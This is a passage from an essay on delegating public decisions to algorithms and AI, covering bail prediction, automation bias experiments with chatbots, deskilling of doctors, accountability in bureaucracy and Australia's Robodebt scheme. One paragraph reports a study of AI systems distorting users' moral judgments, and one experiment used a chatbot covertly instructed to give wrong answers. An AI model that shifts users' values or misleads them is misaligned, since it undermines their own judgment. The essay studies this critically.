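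### Jail before trial

The best-known modern version of Meehl's contest concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to study this decision. They trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from the current charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race.

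They then had to deal with a gap in the data, because the records show whether someone came back only if the judge released him. When an algorithm wants to release someone the judge jailed, nobody can tell whether the algorithm is right, since nobody knows what that person would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100, the researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count as jailed the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest. That leaves 80 people with known outcomes to compare with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges' did.

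Kleinberg and colleagues projected that, across the whole city, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as before, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, though the projections also showed reductions in rearrests, including for violent crimes. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

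The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. To make these projections, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed some of them because of something visible in the courtroom but missing from the file, such as an open threat, the projections are too optimistic. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is more convincing because it avoids this assumption.

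In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein explains the judges' errors. Judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they tend to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges. The strictest judges are also strict with lower-risk defendants. If they were strict only with the riskiest, they could prevent as much crime as they do now while jailing fewer than half as many defendants.

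Not every risk score is good enough to use. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms with the help of psychology, points out that COMPAS uses over 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. Those workers read short summaries, so somebody had already selected and coded the facts for them, and Dawes thought people's expertise lies in that task. The paper favors a method that picks a few facts, fits weights to them and rounds the weights. If Dawes was right that the exact weights matter little, the rounding should do little harm. A defendant's lawyer can also check the sum.

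### From a better prediction to a better decision

At its strongest, the argument for letting the calculation decide runs like this:

1. Officials owe people the most accurate decisions they can give them.
2. How accurate a decision is depends on how well somebody predicts or estimates some fact.
3. A formula with the same information estimates that fact at least as well as officials do, and usually more consistently.
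4. So officials should let the formula decide.

Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes thought that they couldn't, but that an interview wouldn't have told them either. Her grades summed up more than three years of work. Setting them aside for an impression from a half-hour conversation would, he thought, be a kind of conceit, and unfair to the other applicants.

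A great deal of evidence supports the third premise, but the words "with the same information" matter. Dawes was careful to say that no study had shown clinicians to be superior when they and the formula used the same *codable* facts. In the case of the late report, the brother's illness was not recorded in any column. A caseworker who telephones the claimant has information that the formula lacks, and these studies don't show who would do better then.

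The second premise is the weakest. It holds fairly well for bail, because the law names a target and the defendant either returns to court or doesn't. But in sentencing, no later event reveals the correct sentence. The 4-year figure in the example was an assumption, and nobody could have calculated the bias without it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept this point, and Hai-Jew quotes their statement that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because it requires a true value.

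Noise is still measurable without a true value, and it matters, because no serious theory of punishment makes a sentence depend on which judge was free that morning. But reducing noise is not enough to make a decision good. A court that gave every burglar 30 years would have no noise. GPT-5's rulings on the car accident did not vary either, and their consistency alone could not show that they were right.

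American judges disliked having the variability in their sentencing reduced. Federal sentencing guidelines were binding from the 1980s until 2005, when they became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its old level and that the judges were happier. He attributed their resistance to a belief that each judge's own sense of justice is the proper measuring instrument. That belief may be vanity, but it could also be a view about what sentencing is for, and the error equation can't be used to determine which it is.

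Dawes's best answer is to divide the work. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and their opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and the experts how well each bullet did it. The policymakers cared about stopping a person from shooting back, serious injury and harm to bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. Using this formula, they found a bullet that was better than the old one on all three counts, and everyone accepted it.

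In Denver, people set the goal and a calculation found the bullet that met it. This division worked partly because the choice was easy. All but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. If the safest bullet had been useless for stopping anyone, equal weights would not have settled the dispute so peacefully.

The late report is harder to divide this way. Dawes would have the caseworker pick out the relevant facts and code them, and leave the adding to a formula. But almost all the difficulty is in the coding. The caseworker has to decide whether telling a clerk counts as reporting, and whether it helps the claimant, because she wasn't hiding the job, or hurts her, because it suggests she knew she had to report it. Dawes's models can't be used until someone has decided whether each fact counts for or against her, and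 once the caseworker has done that, there is very little left to add up. A language model can help with the coding, but then it is doing what Dawes thought people were good at, and the studies of linear formulas are not evidence of how well it does that.

Mercy doesn't fit the argument either, because a judge can give a dying man a shorter sentence without predicting anything about him. Defenders of formulas can reply that mercy often depends on the judge's mood, and that a man denied it by one judge may deserve it as much as a man granted it by another. Dawes makes a similar point about admissions, where an exception for one applicant means turning down somebody with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. This argument is strong when places are limited but weaker in a criminal court, where a lighter sentence for one defendant doesn't lengthen anyone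 else's.

### The broken leg

Meehl described the most famous exception to his findings. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the formula, because nobody had thought to include broken legs in it.

The caseworker who learns about the brother in hospital seems to be in the same position. Defenders of formulas accept that such cases exist but say that people find far too many of them. A broken leg is unusual because anyone can confirm it and its effect on going to the movies is hardly in doubt. An impression such as "She seemed evasive on the phone" has neither quality, but it can feel just as decisive. Dawes adds that people remember the times when they knew better than the formula and forget the times when they didn't. A hospital he knew stopped using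 a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", though no clinician had ever outperformed it.

Bail courts provide good evidence because many judges now see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Economists compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved alone. They held the share of defendants released fixed, so that a judge who simply wanted to release more people would not look worse at predicting. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than picking cases at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

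So some judges can recognize a broken leg, but most of the judges in that study could not, and a court that lets every judge override the calculation will probably lose accuracy overall. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

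This leaves a case for overrides by people who have shown that they are good at them. An agency can identify these people only by recording how their overrides turn out. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions in advance so that they couldn't forget the failures, and a caseworker could do the same whenever he departs from the risk score. After a year he would know how many of the claimants he trusted had reported late again, though not how many had done so on purpose the first time.

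## Whether delegation weakens people's own judgment

A caseworker who writes down his predictions about claimants and checks them a year later practices his judgment and learns where he went wrong, while one who only signs drafts from an automated system does neither. Some philosophers fear that people who stop practicing will lose the ability to judge, first at work and then in the rest of their lives. Experiments show that people readily adopt a machine's wrong answers, but there is much less evidence about what happens to their own ability afterward.

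### The habituation argument

Aristotle thought that people become fair by acting fairly, as builders learn to build by building, and that practical wisdom takes long experience. The habituation argument applies this to automation:

1. People learn to judge well by making many ordinary judgments, and they keep the ability by continuing to make them.
2. Automated systems are taking over many of these judgments, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to and whom to excuse.
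3. People don't make up for the lost practice elsewhere.
4. So their ability to judge will decline.
5. This ability is part of living well, and not just a means of getting decisions right.
6. So the decline is a loss, even if the systems decide better than people did.

The first three premises are empirical, and the fifth is a claim about value. The argument still works if the formula is both more accurate and fairer than the official it replaces, which is nearly everything that defenders of formulas claim.

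The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, calls such a decline moral deskilling and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots as possible causes. She holds that people need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom or a good character. The same technologies could make people more skilled, but Vallor doubts that markets and culture are pushing the technologies in that direction. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, likewise expects people to lose the skill of making moral decisions unless they work to keep it.

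The first premise is less secure than it sounds. In the studies that compared clinicians with formulas, the more experienced clinicians did no better than the others, so years of practice don't guarantee better predictions. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum suggest a reason in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, where they connect learning both with forming a judgment and with reflecting on what came of acting on it. A caseworker who never hears what happened to the claimants he penalized can't reflect on the results. If his job never taught him much, automating it takes away less than the argument implies.

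The third premise is harder to assess. Someone whose job no longer calls for judgment still has to decide whether to lend money to a brother or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. If judgment is one general ability, these decisions may be enough practice to maintain it. If it consists of many separate skills, they won't keep a caseworker good at deciding claims, but losing that skill also won't make him a worse friend. It is therefore hard to show that automation at work will damage people's judgment in general. The argument is more convincing if machines also take over judgments in private life, as when someone asks a chatbot what to say to a friend.

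People make mistakes when they practice, and a claimant who loses money because of one could also fairly complain that no one asked her whether her case could be used for training. Hospitals accept a similar risk when they let trainees treat patients, but they supervise the trainees and do it because they will need doctors later. The fifth premise alone would be a poor reason to give a claimant a worse decision.

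### Following a machine's wrong answer

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for people's tendency to trust machines too readily. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves human operators with the cases the machine can't handle, while depriving them of the routine practice that would prepare them.

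Doctors are prone to automation bias too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when an AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. In another study, even doctors trained in AI literacy followed wrong advice from a language model.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test how people respond to a chatbot. They used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

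In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

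Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates how often they gave up their own judgment, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. The 14.3-point drop in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the drop on the puzzles where they consulted it was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points.

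Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure made people less accurate, but it did not clearly make them more likely to follow wrong advice. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others, and were also slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so they were checking the advice they got. But when the chatbot available to them was wrong, they still solved only 46 percent of the puzzles, while people with the same incentives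 solved 64 percent of the puzzles they worked on alone.

These experiments measure surrender but not displacement or erosion, because participants had to answer every puzzle themselves and nobody tested them again later. The puzzles also have answers that anyone can check with a little algebra, and a person who copies such an answer from a chatbot might still think hard about whether a claimant deserves a penalty.

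### When surrender improves accuracy

Shaw and Nave's results can be used to work out how good an AI has to be before access to it helps. In round numbers, a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, gains and losses balance when

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 15/40 = 0.375. (The unrounded figures give 0.36.) On these figures, people become more accurate on average whenever the AI is right more than about 38 percent of the time.

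An adviser that is right only 40 percent of the time would improve participants' results, even though they were right 46 percent of the time when working alone. This is possible because they were more likely to accept good advice than bad. Correct advice corrected about 46 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong (25.2 of 54.2 points), while wrong advice spoiled about 31 percent of those they would have got right (14.3 of 45.8). Participants therefore surrendered their judgment only partly, either because they scrutinized the advice a little or because the explanations of correct answers were more convincing.

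The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an agency considers a mistake the AI introduces three times as bad as one the AI fails to prevent, the balance becomes 25*p* = 45(1 − *p*), and the AI has to be right about 64 percent of the time. Good models easily exceed that on puzzles like these. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, Shaw and Nave's participants would have scored about 67 percent, compared with 90 percent if they had copied all of its answers.

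So the philosophers' worry can't be about accuracy alone, because anyone who cares only about average accuracy should often want people to surrender more of their judgment. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they kept to their own judgment.

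The worry about delegation has to concern something else, such as whether people understand their decisions and can answer for them. It can also concern accuracy over a longer period. If everyone in an office copies the AI, the office is only as accurate as the AI. If an update reduces the AI's accuracy from 90 to 30 percent, somebody has to notice, but Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

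### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know the answer can also suspend judgment. For a caseworker, this is often the first step in judging well. If he realizes he doesn't know whether the claimant's brother filled in the earlier form, he has a reason to call her.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests that claim in five experiments. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Few people remember such details, and the text that language models learn from seldom mentions them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

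The table shows how often they did so. In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Replication | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| With money at stake | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
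| With reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| With advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had access to the AI got 9 percent of the questions right, and those without it got 28 percent. So some people who had a correct answer, or could have reached one, must have accepted the AI's wrong answer instead. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

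Money made people consult the AI somewhat less and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no clear sign of this. Where money had an effect, it was similar with and without AI, and far too small to cancel the AI's effect. They conclude that the AI affects people's willingness to suspend judgment rather than their ability to.

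This willingness to answer cost participants money. In the first experiment with money at stake, people without AI got 33 percent of questions right and 46 percent wrong, declined the other 21 percent, and lost an average of about 1 cent per question. People with AI got 17 percent right and 81 percent wrong, declined 2 percent, and lost about 6 cents per question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. The payments made answering a good bet for anyone who thought the answer was more than 50 percent likely to be right, and someone used to good chatbots might reasonably have thought so. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments show that people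 very readily stop suspending judgment when an answer is available. To find out how often this is unreasonable, researchers would have to repeat the experiments with an AI that is usually right and see whether people can tell when it is wrong.

People ask chatbots about values as well as questions with correct answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of real conversations, defines "value judgment distortion" as a pattern in which the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values. One example is surrender on a moral question, where the user adopts the AI's confident verdict without thinking critically about it. The study also classifies whether the AI resisted, for instance by refusing to go along or by correcting a mistake.

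This kind of distortion is hard to identify. A researcher has to decide what the user's authentic values are, but people often work out their values by talking to someone. Suppose Eleanor, who took a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, had asked a chatbot instead. The transcript might show her agreeing at once, but it couldn't show whether she then spent a week thinking about it.

### Doctors working without their AI

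The best-known attempt to measure whether delegation erodes judgment is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

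Before the clinics had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterward, the rate in 648 unaided colonoscopies was 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

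*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of adenomas, so the table's rows aren't directly comparable.

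| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result may be partly due to other changes. Colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to luck.

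The 25.3 percent in the first row is also strange. If the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, they should still have done well with the software on. Instead they found slightly fewer adenomas with it than they used to find without it, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But a change in the patients or the workload would also explain low figures in both columns.

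Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They had practiced for 27 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. If so, doctors search less carefully on days without the software, but could start searching carefully again. The Norwegian result fits this explanation. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be temporary.

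The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out erosion, however. Without adjustment for differences between patients, its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The comparable Polish figure was a 30 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so a decline that large is unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also lasted about two years on average for the less experienced doctors, and without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more in that time if they had never had the software.

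The longest follow-up so far comes from Japan. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving at colonoscopies without AI, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one center and excluded beginners, and that some of its authors had developed the software.

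*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. Doctors found more adenomas with AI, but they found large adenomas more often without it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. If the letter is right, this would be a problem with how doctors search while the software is on, not an erosion of their own judgment. But large tumors are hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

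Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for the loss of skill in colonoscopy, and the evidence about judgment is weaker still. Aristotle compared judging a situation to seeing a shape, so a doctor's trained eye is a reasonable analogy. But an adenoma is either there or not, and a laboratory can examine the tissue. A caseworker's decision about good cause can't be checked that way, so a study of whether the system had eroded the caseworker's judgment would need his unaided decisions to be assessed by people who had never used it.

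### Writing, notebooks and harder work

People who find these fears exaggerated often mention Plato. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who is offered the invention of writing and objects to it. The king predicts that people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. They argue that since writing turned out to be very good, we should expect the same of AI.

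But the king was partly right. Hardly anyone now learns a long poem by heart, and we accept this because writing gave us so much in return. His second prediction also has some support. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which searching the internet led people to overestimate how well they could explain things. So the history of writing shows that people can lose an ability and still be better off. That history also concerns memory rather than judgment. A caseworker who looks up a regulation in a book must still decide what "willful" means, whereas a draft decision already includes an answer.

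A more radical reply is that nothing has been lost, because the tool has become part of the person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that this can happen. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

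The argument of "The Extended Mind" challenges the idea that delegation erodes judgment. The paper describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, and treats the notebook he relies on to remember things as part of his mind. On this view, taking the notebook away would not be a fair test of his memory. Similarly, if a caseworker and his language model form a single mind, a poor score without the model shows only that part of that mind has been removed.

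But the comparison fails in an important way, because Otto has good reason to trust his notebook automatically. He wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time. The caseworker never accepted the contents of the draft before he read it, so if he trusts it automatically, he has surrendered his judgment. The company that supplies the model can also change it overnight without telling him. Unlike Otto's, the caseworker's unaided ability also matters for a practical purpose, since the office needs people who can tell whether the model's decisions are right.

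Marcoccia and colleagues mention a more useful distinction, made by the philosopher Roberto Casati, between a tool that takes over a function and one that supports it. The same model can do either. A caseworker who forms a view first and then reads the model's draft for points he has missed is using the model as support.

The most practical reply is that people's skills move to a higher level. Accountants stopped adding columns by hand and spent more time advising clients, and caseworkers who no longer handle routine claims could spend their time on difficult ones. Automation has historically ended up creating new and richer kinds of work, but *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) argues that present technical, political and economic conditions may well disrupt this pattern. Even if the richer work appears, it may employ far fewer people than casework did.

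Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes three things that can become obsolete: a task, a skill, and the practice through which people acquired an ability. A physician may no longer need to calculate risk scores by hand, but still needs to notice when a score is implausible. A school might drop essays because a model can write them, even though writing essays was how students learned what counts as evidence. Yao recommends asking what an exercise was for before giving it up. Some exercises were only a way to get the product and can be dropped without loss.

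Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't show how much practice anyone needs. But it does point to a weakness in the plan to move caseworkers up to difficult claims. Caseworkers may learn from ordinary files what an ordinary late report looks like, and so how to recognize an unusual one. The first caseworkers to move would have years of experience with ordinary files, but their successors would start on difficult claims without it.

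## Judgment in courts, welfare offices and other public decisions

Caseworkers learn judgment from each other as well as from files. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2021) imagines a team of officials who meet every day to divide up the work and discuss their cases. When software starts allocating the cases, the meetings stop. The work still gets done, but the officials no longer have an occasion to ask each other whether the office is pursuing the right goals.

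### Old data and new beginnings

Herzog builds on Arendt's ideas of plurality, natality and judgment. Plurality means that people are equals and yet each is distinct, a "who" and not just a list of features. Natality is the human ability to begin something new, which Arendt traced to the arrival of a new person with every birth. In judgment, people test their views against other standpoints.

Herzog argues that automated decisions conflict with all three. A hiring program treats an applicant as a set of data points, and more data only makes the categories finer. It also relies on past correlations continuing, so a firm that trains the program on data about its current employees will get more people like them. A rejected applicant can't reason with the program and can only guess which entries to change next time. These objections would apply even to a program that was perfectly accurate and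 free of bias.

Language models have weakened part of this argument. To show that programs can't switch categories, Herzog gives the example of recipe software that can't detect when the guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationships. A language model might well suggest pizza if someone described the evening to it. People can also argue with a language model, and it may change its answer, but if it does so for anyone who pushes hard enough, it is hardly responding to their reasons. This may make little difference in a welfare office, where claimants usually can't talk to the model.

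Herzog would give algorithms the decisions with settled goals and clear criteria for success, and leave people the decisions in which the goal itself is in question. A social worker, for example, often has to work out with a client what they are trying to achieve. Herzog also cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who distinguishes rules, which fix the outcome in advance, from standards, which leave officials to fit the outcome to the facts. Citron holds that agencies shouldn't automate decisions that call for standards.

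Herzog sensibly adds that it matters who would decide if the algorithm didn't. A single official may be prejudiced or corrupt, so the best alternative may be a varied group of people who discuss the case, though few offices could afford that for forty files a day.

She also expects the losses to fall unevenly. Executives will still have meetings, while junior staff and people who depend on public services will deal with software. Each system may look harmless when an agency buys it, and nobody is responsible for adding up the losses across all of them.

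### Rule by nobody

Long before computers ran public offices, Arendt worried that no one in them could be held accountable. She called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" in *The Human Condition* (1958), and argued in "Reflections on Violence" (1969) that it could be the worst kind of tyranny. Political thinkers had traditionally called a government tyrannical if it didn't have to account for itself, and under a bureaucracy, Arendt wrote, there is "no one left who could even be asked to answer".

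Suppose the claimant asks why the thirty-day rule penalized her. The caseworker replies that the computer decided, the programmers say they followed the policy, and the policy branch says it has never seen her file. All of them are telling the truth. Staff in an office that runs on paper can also refer her from one person to the next without an answer, but there she might eventually find a clerk willing to make an exception.

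Software can also make it easier to find out who made a decision. A rule written into software has a date and usually an author, while an official's private habit of distrusting people who speak poor English leaves no record. Whether anyone answers for the decisions depends largely on whether the agency has made somebody responsible for the rule.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a human should remain answerable for some public decisions, the "non-delegable core", however good the machine's output becomes. They reason that governing includes being accountable, so a better model would not refute their argument, although it would refute Weizenbaum's complaint that computers lack wisdom. But an agency could technically comply by having one official sign three hundred drafts a day, which would make her answerable for decisions she had not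 really made.

### Individual justice

The computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a different reason for keeping people involved. In "Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops" (2022), he discusses individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalizing from other cases. Applied to scores, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Officials owe each person a decision on the facts of her own case.
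2. A score reports what happened with other people who had similar recorded features.
3. Two people can share those features and still differ in ways that should affect the decision.
4. So an official who relies only on the score has not assessed the person's own case.
5. Somebody therefore has to look at the case itself, and this takes human judgment.

People generalize too. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody could make decisions without generalizing. A caseworker might believe the claimant because people who are hiding a job don't usually mention it to a clerk. That judgment also rests on other cases, and on fewer of them than the score is based on.

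People may even generalize more crudely than a formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges decide. In one experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, and a later study of two British courts found much the same. American courts claim to weigh up to thirteen factors when they assess whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but they seem to use two.

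This reply defeats the idea that anyone can judge a case without generalizing, but some ways of generalizing still respond better to the facts of a case than others. A caseworker who hears about the brother in hospital can drop his assumption about late reports, while the score has no column for that information. Individual justice is therefore better understood as a right to have the relevant facts considered, whatever they turn out to be. On that reading, a language model that takes in the whole file may serve the claimant better than a tired official, and the fifth step needs a separate argument. Binns also recognizes a tension with consistency, since officials free to respond to each case may treat two similar people differently.

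Many people seem to want something close to individual justice. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants thought AI could handle mechanical tasks but not morally complex ones, and they valued being able to go beyond the formal criteria, which the researchers call negotiability. The workshops took place in 2019 and used hypothetical cases, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now, but they are better evidence of what people want from whoever decides. However, negotiability favors people who negotiate well, so it would probably disadvantage someone who reads little English.

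### From the counter to the design office

When software takes over a decision, some of the official's discretion goes to the people who design the software. "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes this shift in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had earlier called police officers, teachers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats", because their many small decisions about individuals add up to policy.

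According to Bovens and Zouridis, computers at first only recorded what officials decided. Then officials began filling in forms on a screen, which limited the answers they could give. Eventually the computer handled nearly every case by itself. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, a computer matches the license plate to an owner, and the owner gets a fine in the mail. The remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer the public's questions.

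When a program makes the decisions, officials can no longer do favors for people they like, which is a gain. But the program's designers now decide what the law's words mean in practice, for instance when a student counts as living away from home. Parliaments and courts have long supervised officials but have very little experience supervising designers. If a judge cancels one fine, the program may go on issuing others like it.

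With newer systems, discretion moves even further away. The company that trains a language model influences how it interprets a word like "willful", and that company may never have heard of the benefit.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-known failures of automated welfare, ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits. Its central calculation was a simple average, which needed no artificial intelligence.

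Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual totals from employers. The scheme worked roughly as follows:

1. A computer compared the tax office's total with the earnings that the person had reported to the welfare agency.
2. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain, sometimes years after the job had ended.
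3. If she didn't reply or couldn't supply details such as old payslips, the system spread the total evenly over the period in the tax record, which was often the whole year.
4. It recalculated her benefit from these averages and billed her for the difference, often with a 10 percent penalty.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and gets the full $500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

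Her annual earnings are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income she would be entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850. With the penalty, her bill is $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also hide a real debt. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next was entitled to $950 in total, but averaging would give $1,000. Such errors didn't cancel out those in the other direction, because the agency pursued people only when averaging produced a debt.

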